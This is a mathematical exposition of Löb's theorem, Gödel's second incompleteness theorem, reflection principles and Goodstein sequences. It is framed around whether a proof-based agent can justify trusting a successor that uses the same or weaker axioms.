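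A theory fails to prove a sentence exactly when adding the sentence's negation leaves the theory consistent. The negation of σ is Con(PA), so "PA does not prove σ" is equivalent to Con(PA + Con(PA)). PA + Con(PA) is the parent's own set of axioms, so by Gödel's second theorem the parent cannot prove that it is consistent.

The same obstacle appears in the reflection schema. The parent has "not σ" as an axiom, so for it the instance □_PA σ → σ is equivalent to "not □_PA σ", which states the parent's own consistency. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (Cheng, 2024) gives this argument and adds that PA + "PA is 1-consistent" does prove the missing statement.

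The parent could take Con(PA + Con(PA)) as a further axiom, but the same difficulty would return. Suppose the parent's axioms are PA + π, where π is any Π1 sentence. Then "not π" is Σ1, and the instance □_PA(not π) → not π is equivalent, given π, to Con(PA + π). This is the consistency of the parent's own axioms, which the parent cannot prove if it is consistent. So no Π1 axiom lets a consistent parent prove that PA is right about all Σ1 sentences.

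PA is right about them if its axioms are true of the natural numbers. In that case, the successor would never start the program, and building the successor would be harmless. But the parent can rely only on Con(PA), so it has to reject the successor.

### The ladder from consistency to soundness

The parent needs the Σ1-soundness of PA, which is the same as 1-consistency. Cheng defines a theory as 1-consistent if it never proves that some number passes a check while also proving, for each individual number, that it fails the check. PA + not-Con(PA) is not 1-consistent because it proves both.

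Trusting T's proofs of Σ1 sentences is also enough for Π2 goals such as "every request is eventually answered". Suppose T proves this sentence, but request 17 is never answered. Then T also proves "request 17 is eventually answered", which is a false Σ1 sentence. A Σ1-sound theory proves no false Σ1 sentences, so T is not Σ1-sound.

*A Uniform Characterization of Σ1-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2015) uses the same step, that a false Π2 theorem has a false instance, which the theory also proves. The step also works at higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. Łełyk and Walsh state that n-consistency, Σₙ-soundness and Πₙ₊₁-soundness are equivalent for every theory that extends elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak theory with exponentiation and with induction only for bounded formulas. EA proves this equivalence, so a parent with stronger axioms can use whichever form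 is most convenient.

| n | What n-consistency guarantees | Sample goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T is right about Δ0 and Π1 sentences | "the vault is never opened" |
| 1 | T is right about Σ1 and Π2 sentences | "the lever is pressed at some time"; "every request is eventually answered" |
| 2 | T is right about Σ2 and Π3 sentences | "from some day on, the machine never breaks down"; "every leak is eventually sealed for good" |
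| 3 | T is right about Σ3 and Π4 sentences | "some server eventually answers every request it receives"; "every site has such a server" |

The goals in the last row have this form only if there is no limit on the number of servers and sites. With three servers, for example, "some server" is short for a list of three cases.

From n = 1 upwards, the parent can worry less about how it describes the action. "Never touch the lever" caused trouble for a parent that trusted only consistency, because b → G was then neither Σ1 nor Π1 in general. With "the vault is never opened" as the goal, b → G is equivalent to

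for every t there is an s such that the successor touches the lever at step s or the vault is closed at step t

This is Π2, so 1-consistency is sufficient. The same holds for every other combination of a Δ0, Σ1 or Π1 action with a goal from the first two rows.

Each level of the ladder is strictly stronger than the one below. To see this for PA, let σ be the Σₙ₊₁ sentence "PA is not n-consistent". For a parent with the axioms PA + "PA is n-consistent", the instance □_PA σ → σ again amounts to the parent's own consistency, which the parent cannot prove but which would follow from the (n+1)-consistency of PA. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2016) credits the classical result to Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy and extends it to a weakened form of reflection.

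### How long the parent may have to wait

Suppose the successor has a proof that the lever will be pressed at some time. If its axioms are Σ1-sound, the lever will be pressed, but the parent may also want to know how long this can take. *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (Kolmakov, 2021) studies a function that gives a bound. For a theory T, let R(x) be the least number y such that every Σ1 sentence with a T-proof coded by x or less has a witness no greater than y. If the successor's proof in T has code number x and the witness is the step at which the lever is pressed, then the lever is pressed by step R(x).

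When T is Σ1-sound, a program can compute R(x). It lists the finitely many proofs up to x and searches for a witness to each Σ1 sentence they prove. All the searches end because all the sentences are true. If T proves a false Σ1 sentence, the search for its witness never ends, and R is undefined from that proof onwards. So R(x) is defined for every x exactly when T is 1-consistent.

Kolmakov shows that R eventually exceeds every non-decreasing function that is provably total in T. A computable function f is *provably total* in T if some Σ1 formula φ(x, y) is true exactly when f(x) = y, and T proves "for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y)". The idea is that a proof that f is total gives, for each n, a proof that f(n) is defined that is not much longer than the numeral for n. We can write the sentence stating that f(n) is defined so that any witness to it is at least f(n). R is therefore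 at least f(n) at an input not much larger than n, and a small adjustment to f removes the difference between that input and n.

T therefore cannot prove that R is total. If it could, it could also prove that R(x) + 1 is total, and R would eventually have to exceed R + 1. Yet for each particular x, T proves that R(x) is defined, and even EA can prove that T does this for every x.

### Goodstein sequences

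Mathematicians have found goals that separate consistency from 1-consistency without referring to proofs. The best known uses sequences that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and their exponents in turn, written the same way until no number larger than 2 remains. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on.

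If the starting number is 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If it is 4, the first terms are:

- 2² = 4
- 3³ − 1 = 26, which in base 3 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2
- 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41
- 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 + 1 − 1 = 60

The sequence from 4 keeps growing for a very long time, but it does reach 0, after 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 steps.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, sets out the argument, which uses ordinals, an extension of the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω. If one replaces the base by ω throughout, the terms above become

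- ω^ω
- ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2
- ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1
- ω² × 2 + ω × 2

Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't change the ordinal, because ω replaces both. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. The ordinals therefore decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, the numbers must reach 0. All these ordinals are below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

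The sentence "for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0" is Π2, like the goal about requests, and we can turn it into such a goal. Let request m be to run the sequence from m and ring a bell when it reaches 0. The successor uses PA, and before each run it looks for a proof that the run will end.

It will always find a proof. Each starting number corresponds to some ordinal below ε₀, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can carry out induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀. That is enough to prove that the sequence from that number ends. PA can also prove that such a proof exists for every m, since the proofs are all built the same way. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) states the corresponding fact for a closely related function, F_ε₀, which is that a weak fragment of PA proves "for every x, PA proves that F_ε₀(x) is defined".

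A parent that uses PA can prove that for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0. But it cannot prove that the sequence reaches 0 for every m, as Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982. The parent therefore knows that the successor will have a valid proof for every request, but cannot conclude that the bell will ring every time.

A year after Kirby and Paris, Adam Cichon gave a shorter proof, which compares rates of growth. It uses a family of functions that starts with F₀(x) = x + 1. To compute Fₙ₊₁(x), one starts with x and applies Fₙ a total of x + 1 times. So F₁(x) is 2x + 1, and F₂(x) is (x + 1) × 2ˣ⁺¹ − 1. F₃(2) is 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 1, which is the base at which the Goodstein sequence from 4 reaches 0. The family continues through infinite indices. F_ω(x) is Fₓ₊₁(x), which grows faster than every Fₙ with a finite index. As Rathjen explains, F_ε₀ eventually exceeds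 every provably total function of PA. Cichon showed that one can compute F_ε₀ from the lengths of Goodstein sequences with only elementary operations. So PA can't prove that all these sequences end, because F_ε₀ would then be provably total in PA, which is impossible.

### Why adding consistency does not help

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their draft that adding Con(PA) to the parent's axioms would not help it, but they marked their version of the claim as unchecked. The claim follows from the standard theorem that true Π1 axioms add no provably total functions. Freund (2020) gives a short proof in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength*.

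Let ψ be a true Π1 sentence, such as Con(PA). Suppose that PA + ψ proves a function f total, using the Σ1 formula φ(x, y). Then PA proves

for every x there is a y such that (ψ → φ(x, y))

The formula ψ → φ(x, y) means "not ψ, or φ(x, y)". Since "not ψ" is Σ1, the formula is equivalent to a Σ1 formula. Since ψ is true, it holds for the same pairs of numbers as φ(x, y), so it defines the same function. PA therefore already proved f total under this other definition.

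If PA + Con(PA) proved that every Goodstein sequence ends, the function giving their lengths would be provably total in PA + Con(PA), and so in PA. Cichon's argument rules this out, because it depends on how fast the function grows and not on which formula defines it. Adding Con(PA + Con(PA)) or any number of other true consistency statements would not help, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and finitely many Π1 sentences can be combined into one.

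Con(PA) lets the parent prove some new Π2 sentences. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) describes how to construct definitions that yield such sentences, and the same idea works for a server. Suppose a server answers request x with x + 1, but first checks that no number up to x codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. If it finds such a number, it hangs. PA cannot prove that this server answers every request, because that would imply Con(PA), but PA + Con(PA) can. However, PA could already prove x + 1 total using a simpler definition, and the same is true of the number of steps the server takes. Con(PA) therefore lets the parent approve more server designs, but none with waiting times that outgrow the provably total functions of PA.

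The choice between local and uniform reflection also matters here. Freund extends the theorem to true Σ2 axioms. A true Σ2 sentence has the form "some x satisfies ψ(x)", where ψ is Π1, so it follows from a true Π1 sentence ψ(n) for some particular n. For any Σ2 sentence φ, the local instance □φ → φ is equivalent to a Σ2 sentence, since "not □φ" is Π1. A parent could therefore assume local reflection for every Σ2 sentence and still be unable to prove that all Goodstein sequences end. Local reflection for Σ1 sentences is particularly unhelpful, because it only lets the parent infer, for example, "the sequence from 4 ends" from "PA proves that the sequence from 4 ends", and PA already proves that conclusion.

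The 1-consistency of PA is enough for the parent to accept the successor with the bell. The parent has already proved that for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends. 1-consistency gives the parent uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences, so it can conclude that for every m, the sequence from m ends.

A more general version of the goal needs exactly this much trust. In this version, the base can grow by any primitive recursive rule, meaning a fixed rule that a program can compute with loops whose lengths are set in advance, instead of rising by one at each step. Cheng reports that, over PA, "every Goodstein sequence with a primitive recursive rule reaches 0" is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. Several other combinatorial statements have the same strength, including the Paris–Harrington principle, a strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem about finding uniform subsets in coloured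 sets.

The parent needs a source for its trust that PA is 1-consistent, because this is a Π2 sentence that neither PA nor any collection of true Π1 axioms proves. One source is Gentzen's method, which uses induction up to ε₀. The method is best known for proving that PA is consistent, but *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) points out that it can be developed to prove that PA is 1-consistent too. A parent that accepts this induction can therefore license a successor that reasons in PA and has an open-ended goal.

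## Why no theory can grant itself either kind of trust

A parent that accepts induction up to ε₀ can approve a successor that reasons in PA. PA does not prove this induction principle, so the successor is weaker than its parent. For every generation to use the same design, parent and successor must use the same axioms T. The parent then has to prove a reflection sentence about its own theory, and two theorems limit what it can prove.

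- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).
- Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Both hold for every computably axiomatised theory that contains IΣ₁, the part of PA that has induction axioms only for Σ₁ formulas. Saitou and Noguchi verified both with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026). They know of no earlier computer-checked proof of Gödel's theorem that works entirely within arithmetic.

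The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because a conditional follows from its second half. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that T proves the reflection sentences for its own theorems and no others. The parent can therefore trust its axioms about φ only if those axioms already prove φ.

Weaver gives the example of a machine whose assistant uses the same axioms. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A, the machine cannot infer A. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

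### Three facts about provability

The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about □. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb published them in 1955 to replace more complicated conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939.

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first is Σ1-completeness again, with the code number of the proof as the witness. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and T can verify this for all proofs at once. The third is provable Σ1-completeness applied to the Σ1 sentence □φ. It means T can prove the first fact about itself, that if there is a proof of φ, there is also a proof that there is one.

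None of these conditions gives φ → □φ for every φ. For example, "The vault is never opened" may be true even if T does not prove it.

### A sentence about its own provability

The proof also needs a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

so that L is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then φ". A sentence cannot contain a full quotation of itself, but it can describe a calculation that yields its own code number. Let D(x) be the formula

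if T proves the sentence that results from writing the numeral for x into the formula with code number x, then φ

Let d be the code number of this formula, and let L be D(d), the sentence formed by putting the numeral for d into D(x). L is then about the sentence formed by putting the numeral for d into the formula with code number d. That formula is D(x), so the sentence is L itself. The substitution is a mechanical operation on code numbers, and T can carry it out, so T proves the equivalence.

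### Löb's theorem line by line

Let φ be any sentence, such as "the vault is never opened", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ). We chose L so that this holds.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T proves the left-to-right half of line 1, so by the first condition it also proves that this half is provable.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). This follows from line 2 by using the second condition twice. In words, if L is provable and it is also provable that L is provable, then φ is provable.
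4. □L → □□L. This is the third condition.
5. □L → □φ. Lines 3 and 4 together show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ.
6. □φ → φ. This is the assumption that T proves its own reflection sentence for φ.
7. □L → φ. By lines 5 and 6, if L is provable, then φ is true.
8. L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
9. □L. T has now proved L, so by the first condition it proves □L.
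10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

T has therefore proved that the vault is never opened, without any information about the vault. The first five lines hold for every φ, whether or not T proves the reflection sentence. Line 6 uses the assumption that T does prove it to go from "φ would be provable" to "φ would be true". This proves L, and the proof of L then yields φ.

If the vault opens at step 500 and T is consistent, T cannot prove that the vault never opens. In that case T does not prove the reflection sentence either.

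Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had shown that PA does not prove a sentence that is equivalent in PA to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence B that is equivalent in PA to its own provability. By Löb's theorem it does, because half of the equivalence is □B → B. The answer was not obvious, because at first sight B could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without contradiction.

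Löb also showed that the argument can take place inside the theory. PA proves

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

for every φ. The parent can therefore work out beforehand that a successor with the same axioms will be under the same restriction when it considers a successor of its own.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. The reflection sentence is then equivalent to Con(T), so if T proves Con(T), it proves 0 = 1. L becomes a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove L", which is the kind of sentence Gödel used. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) goes in the other direction, turning its proof of Gödel's theorem into a proof of Löb's by replacing the contradiction with φ throughout. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) suggests proving Löb's theorem first and obtaining Gödel's as a corollary.

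### A second proof, from Gödel's theorem

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's theorem applied to the theory T + not-φ, as Sevilla Molina shows in *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, where □ still refers to proofs in T.

1. T proves "if not φ, then not □φ", which is the same conditional turned round.
2. T + not-φ therefore proves "not □φ", meaning that T does not prove φ.
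3. "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T + not-φ is consistent".
4. T + not-φ therefore proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, T + not-φ is inconsistent.
6. T therefore proves φ.

Step 3 follows from proof by contradiction. If T + not-φ leads to a contradiction, T can prove φ by assuming not-φ and deriving that contradiction. Conversely, if T proves φ, then T + not-φ proves both φ and its negation. Each direction simply converts one proof into another, and T can also prove that the conversion works, so step 4 follows from step 2.

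The argument is not circular, because the ten-line proof with 0 = 1 in place of φ establishes Gödel's theorem for all these theories, including T + not-φ.

It is unclear who found this second proof. In a 2012 mailing-list discussion titled *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, Koskensilta credited it to Georg Kreisel. The logician Craig Smorynski replied that he had rediscovered it around 1974. Dana Scott had told him it was Kreisel's, he said, but Kreisel denied ever having seen it. The earliest discovery Smorynski knew of was Saul Kripke's, in 1967.

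### Trust in T about one sentence

Step 3 also gives another way to read a reflection sentence. T proves that □φ → φ is equivalent to

if φ is false, then T + not-φ is consistent

Trusting T about φ therefore means trusting that, if φ is false, T + not-φ is consistent. This is why some goals require only Con(T) and others require more.

| φ | What the parent has to trust | Is Con(T) enough? |
|---|---|---|
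| "0 = 1" | T + "0 and 1 differ" is consistent | Yes, because T already proves that 0 and 1 differ |
| "the vault is never opened" | If the vault is opened at some time, adding this fact to T causes no contradiction | Yes, because T already proves every true Σ1 sentence |
| "the lever is pressed at some time" | If the lever is never pressed, adding this fact to T causes no contradiction | Not in general, because T may wrongly prove that the lever is pressed |

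In the first two rows, if the added sentence not-φ is true, T already proves it, so T + not-φ has the same theorems as T. In the third row, the added sentence is Π1, and T may not already prove it even if it is true. The definition of n-consistency follows the same pattern, because the true Πₙ sentences it adds to T are the negations of false Σₙ sentences.

### What each theorem rules out

Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove the reflection sentence for 0 = 1, or for any other sentence that T refutes. Since 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence, T cannot prove the whole Π1 schema, and so it cannot prove the full soundness schema either.

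But the parent may not need a whole schema. With three buttons, it needed three reflection sentences, one for each action. In a fully described world with a single goal, it needed only □G → G. If T refuted G and the corresponding sentences for the three actions, Gödel's theorem would prevent T from proving their reflection sentences, but T may well leave them undecided.

If T does not decide a sentence, the reflection sentence for it need not imply Con(T). Suppose the successor has already started a program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and presses the lever if it finds one, and let φ be "the lever is pressed at some time". PA proves that φ is equivalent to not-Con(PA), so PA + not-Con(PA) proves φ and therefore also proves the reflection sentence □_PA φ → φ. Since this theory is consistent and refutes Con(PA), the reflection sentence does not imply Con(PA).

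That PA does not prove Con(PA) is therefore not enough to show that PA doesn't prove this reflection sentence, but we can show it with Löb's theorem. If PA proved the reflection sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the lever is pressed, and hence that PA is inconsistent. PA is sound, so it does not prove that PA is inconsistent.

For each sentence φ, Löb's theorem for T in effect uses Gödel's second theorem for T + not-φ. If T refutes φ, this theory has the same theorems as T, and Gödel's theorem for T is enough. If T leaves φ undecided, T + not-φ is stronger than T, and its inability to prove its own consistency is a further fact. Smorynski states that, in general, Löb's theorem for T is equivalent to Gödel's second theorem for all finite extensions of T.

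A proof-based agent's inability to prove itself consistent is therefore only part of why it cannot trust a copy of itself. By Löb's theorem, T also cannot prove that it is right about a particular sentence unless it already proves that sentence. So the parent cannot avoid the problem by proving only that T is right about one lever, or only that T is right about sentences concerning the goal.

Adding Con(T) to the parent's axioms doesn't help either if the successor is to have the same axioms. The parent's theory is then T + Con(T), and both theorems apply to that theory. The parent can now build a successor that uses T and guards the vault, but it has no proof that a successor using T + Con(T) would guard the vault safely.

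### A consistency statement that T can prove

Gödel's theorem depends on how one expresses consistency. Barkley Rosser introduced a different notion of proof, in which a sentence φ has a *Rosser proof* if some number codes a T-proof of φ and no smaller number codes a T-proof of not-φ. If T is consistent, a sentence has a Rosser proof exactly when it has an ordinary one.

Yet T proves that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. T has an ordinary proof, with code number p, that 0 and 1 differ. A Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code number smaller than p, and T proves case by case that none of these finitely many numbers codes a proof of 0 = 1. Saitou and Noguchi include a general version of this result, which Japanese logicians often call Kreisel's remark.

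This consistency statement does not help the parent. Suppose the successor acts only on Rosser proofs and finds one of "the vault is never opened". If the vault is opened at step 500, T proves that it is open then, and so refutes the claim. But the refutation may have a larger code number than the successor's proof, which then still counts as a Rosser proof.

With ordinary proofs, the parent used the second condition on □ to combine the proof and the refutation into a proof of 0 = 1, which contradicted Con(T). Rosser provability must violate either the second or the third condition, since otherwise the ten-line argument would show that T is inconsistent. The new statement requires so little of T that the parent can prove it but cannot infer from it that the vault stays closed.

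Rephrasing consistency while keeping ordinary proofs does not necessarily make it easier to prove. Saitou and Noguchi also verified a version of Gödel's theorem, usually credited to Jeroslow, in which consistency is expressed as the statement that no sentence is both provable and refutable.

### Two agents that vouch for each other

If no agent can vouch for itself, perhaps two agents with different axioms can vouch for each other. Suppose one agent reasons in S and the other in T, and each would build the other to keep the vault closed. The first must then prove Con(T) in S, and the second must prove Con(S) in T.

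Suppose they both have one. The agent with S can reason as follows:

1. T is consistent, so every Π1 sentence that T proves is true.
2. T proves Con(S). (The agent can check the other agent's proof.)
3. Con(S) is a Π1 sentence, so it is true.

S has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem S is inconsistent. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that T is inconsistent too.

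Adding more agents does not help. Suppose that S proves Con(T), T proves Con(U), and U proves Con(S). Because T proves Con(U), it also proves every Π1 sentence that U proves, including Con(S). S and T therefore prove each other's consistency, which is the previous case. Łełyk and Walsh state the result for circles of any length. Their argument requires the chain to return to a theory it has already used, so it does not rule out an endless chain of different theories.

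The agents might try to trust each other about only one sentence φ, such as "the lever is pressed at some time". S would then prove □_T φ → φ, and T would prove □_S φ → φ. Neither sentence is an instance of self-trust, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them directly. But the method of the second proof does:

1. S + not-φ proves that T does not prove φ, and therefore that T + not-φ is consistent.
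2. T + not-φ proves that S does not prove φ, and therefore that S + not-φ is consistent.
3. These two theories prove each other consistent, so both are inconsistent.
4. S and T therefore both prove φ.

Two agents can therefore vouch for each other about the lever only if each can already prove from its own axioms that the lever will be pressed.

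## Trusting only goal sentences, or only Σ1 sentences

The parent's derivation used the reflection schema only for sentences of the form b → G. A natural repair is to let T assert the schema for those sentences and no others:

□_T(b → G) → (b → G)

for each action b open to an agent that reasons in T. These axioms concern only the agent's actions and the goal.

The new axioms of T refer to T itself. This is possible because a program lists T's axioms, and the substitution that made L refer to itself also lets the program use its own code number. T is therefore a computably axiomatised theory, consisting of PA and the new axioms, so Löb's theorem applies to it.

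Restricting the reflection schema to goal sentences makes no difference, because Löb's theorem needs only one reflection sentence at a time. T has the reflection sentence for b → G as an axiom, so by Löb's theorem T proves b → G. The parent wanted to use a proof that an action works to conclude that it does, but T now proves that every action works, good or bad.

### One axiom for all the actions

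If there are infinitely many actions, the parent needs the uniform version, with a variable for the action. Let ψ be the sentence "for every b, b → G". T then proves:

1. □ψ → for every b, □(b → G). A proof of the general sentence yields a proof of each case.
2. For every b, □(b → G) → (b → G). This is the new axiom.
3. □ψ → ψ. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ψ. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

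So T proves the single sentence that every action reaches the goal. Conversely, ψ implies the new axiom by logic alone, since a conditional follows from its second half. T therefore has exactly the same theorems as PA + ψ, so adding trust restricted to the goal amounts to adding the claim that no action can fail.

If the axiom also covers the parent's own actions, T proves "if the parent builds this successor, the goal is reached" for every design, including one that has no proof checker and writes 3 and 5 immediately. Inspecting a design then has no effect on whether the parent may build it.

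### What happens to the two registers

Suppose that each register can hold a whole number from 0 to 255, and that the goal is again a sum of 8 and a product of 12. Of the 65,536 pairs the successor could write, only 2 and 6, in either order, reach the goal. With the new axioms, T licenses all of them. For the pair 1 and 1, the argument continues as follows:

1. T proves "if the successor writes 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the product is 12". This follows from Löb's theorem.
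2. T proves "if the successor writes 1 and 1, the sum is 2". This follows from the successor's design and ordinary arithmetic.
3. T therefore proves that the successor does not write 1 and 1.
4. Line 1 licenses the action. If the successor takes it, "the successor writes 1 and 1" is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so T is inconsistent.

The successor acts despite the proof in line 3, because its rule is to act when it finds a proof of b → G, and it has found one. The registers end up with the wrong numbers, and the outcome costs $1000.

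T has such a proof for each of the 65,534 wrong pairs. It also proves that the successor will write something, because the successor's search ends after finitely many steps and T can reproduce those steps. T therefore proves that the successor will write 2 and 6 in some order. If the successor writes any other pair, that theorem is false and T is inconsistent.

The result is worse if the puzzle has no solution. Suppose the goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 13. A successor with sound axioms would leave the registers unchanged, but one with the new axioms finds a proof for some pair and writes it. T proves both that this pair solves the puzzle and that no pair does, so T is inconsistent whichever pair the successor finds first.

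### A lucky first choice

With a product of 12, the successor may appear to work perfectly. The direct proof for 2 and 6 needs little more than the facts that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. If the successor finds this proof before any of the Löbian ones, it writes 2 and 6 and reaches the goal.

In that case the new axioms are all true. Each b → G holds either because G is true, as for the pair 2 and 6, or because b is false, as for every other pair, since the successor takes only one action. So if PA is sound, T is sound too, and neither the successor's behaviour nor a search for contradictions in T would reveal a fault.

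In another version of the example, only the order of the search changes. The successor considers one pair at a time, starting with 1 and 1, and looks for a proof up to some generous length before it moves on. It finds the Löbian proof for 1 and 1 and writes those numbers. The corresponding theory is inconsistent, although its axioms have the same form as before. Whether the axioms are true depends on what the successor does, which depends on which proof it finds first.

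The order of search can also matter when nobody has added a reflection axiom. *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* describes a car that can take a fast route, arriving at 1 pm, or a slow one, arriving at 2 pm. It lists sentences that assign an arrival time to each route, shuffles them, and looks for a proof of each in turn. Once it has proved one, it takes the route with the earlier time in that sentence. In the story, the first sentence on the list is

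if the car takes the fast route, it arrives at 3 pm, and if it takes the slow route, it arrives at 2 pm

Suppose the car finds a proof of this sentence. It then takes the slow route, so it does not take the fast one. The first half of the sentence is true because its condition is false, and the second half is true because the slow route does lead to arrival at 2 pm. The car can follow this reasoning about its own program, so it proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it proves the sentence, and it takes the slow route. (The car only considers proofs of up to a million characters, so this step needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

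Unlike the register theory with 1 and 1, the car's axioms remain consistent here. The reflection sentence is true because the car, on finding the proof, acts in a way that makes the conclusion true. But the car still chose poorly, and a different shuffle could have sent it along the fast route.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* finds a similar weakness in a chain of agents that can quit, continue or explode. The agents can use Löb's theorem to trust one another if they consider their options in a suitable order, but this trust fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct claim about continuing. The post concludes that such reasoning is not a robust basis for trusting successors whose actions the parent cannot predict.

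### Σ1 sentences, Π1 sentences and bounded checks

T could assert reflection for a class Γ of arithmetical sentences instead of for sentences about particular actions. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023) describes such a schema as a formal statement of Γ-soundness.

A theory such as PA already proves many instances of the Σ1 schema, which may make the schema look modest, but those instances are little use to a parent that has to decide before anyone knows whether the lever will be pressed. A Σ1-sound T proves exactly the true Σ1 sentences, so by Löb's theorem it proves reflection for exactly those sentences. If the lever is pressed at step four million, T can prove the reflection sentence by calculating four million steps, but that calculation also shows that the lever is pressed. If the lever is never pressed, the parent needs the reflection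 sentence to rule out a false proof that it is pressed, and T does not prove that reflection sentence.

The missing instances are nevertheless true. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* cites Feferman's theorem that every instance of local reflection for a theory follows from that theory together with the true Π1 sentences. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ. If T does not prove φ, then "T does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence that T cannot prove, and adding it to T yields □φ → φ because it negates □φ.

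Suppose T's axioms include the whole Σ1 reflection schema for T itself. The sentence 0 = 1 is Δ0, so it is also Σ1, and its reflection sentence is equivalent to Con(T). T therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives the same result directly, because it implies that T proves every Σ1 sentence, including 0 = 1.

The Π1 schema is equivalent to Con(T), so a theory that asserts it about itself is inconsistent too. A parent whose only goal is to keep the vault closed needs to trust its successor very little, but it cannot trust its own axioms even that much. Restricting the schema further, to Δ0 sentences such as "the task is done by noon", does not help. T can settle each of these sentences by a bounded calculation, but the schema still includes the case for 0 = 1 and is still equivalent to Con(T).

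The table compares these restrictions. The second and third columns describe the schema when it is not an axiom of T, and the last column describes what happens when T asserts the schema about itself.

| Class | What the schema amounts to | Instances a sound T already proves | Result if T asserts the schema about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences b → G | T is right about which actions reach the goal | Those for which T proves b → G | Collapse: T proves b → G for every b, and is inconsistent if the agent takes an action that fails |
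| Δ0 | Con(T) | Those for true Δ0 sentences | Collapse: T is inconsistent |
| Π1 | Con(T) | Those for the Π1 sentences T proves, which are not all the true ones | Collapse: T is inconsistent |
| Σ1 | T is right about each Σ1 sentence, which implies Con(T) | Those for true Σ1 sentences | Collapse: T is inconsistent |
| All sentences | T is right about each sentence | Those for the theorems of T | Collapse: T is inconsistent |

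### Leaving out the sentences that cause trouble

Including 0 = 1 in the class quickly makes these theories inconsistent. Löb's theorem still applies to the sentences that remain after we remove 0 = 1 and every other sentence that T would refute without the schema.

Suppose that a program controls the lever and never presses it, but PA can neither prove nor refute that the lever is pressed at some time. Let T be PA plus one reflection sentence about T itself, "if T proves that the lever is pressed at some time, then it is." This axiom is meant to guarantee that T is right about the lever, but with it T proves that the lever is pressed, which is false. T is still consistent, because PA cannot refute that the lever is pressed, but unlike PA it is not Σ1-sound.

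If T asserts reflection about itself for two sentences, it may become inconsistent even if PA refutes neither. Suppose one is "the first press of the lever comes at an even-numbered step", the other is "the first press of the lever comes at an odd-numbered step", and PA leaves both undecided. Both pass the filter, but T proves both, and they contradict each other.

One could still defend the search for a suitable class, since many impossibility results allow useful special cases. No program can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but this is easy to decide for programs whose loops all have lengths set in advance, because they always stop. Perhaps Löb's theorem similarly rules out self-trust in general but still allows it for some useful class of goals.

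The comparison fails because Löb's theorem applies to individual sentences. T can prove the schema's instance for a sentence only if it already proves that sentence. T can therefore prove the schema for a class of sentences only if it already proves every sentence in the class, and then the parent doesn't need the schema.

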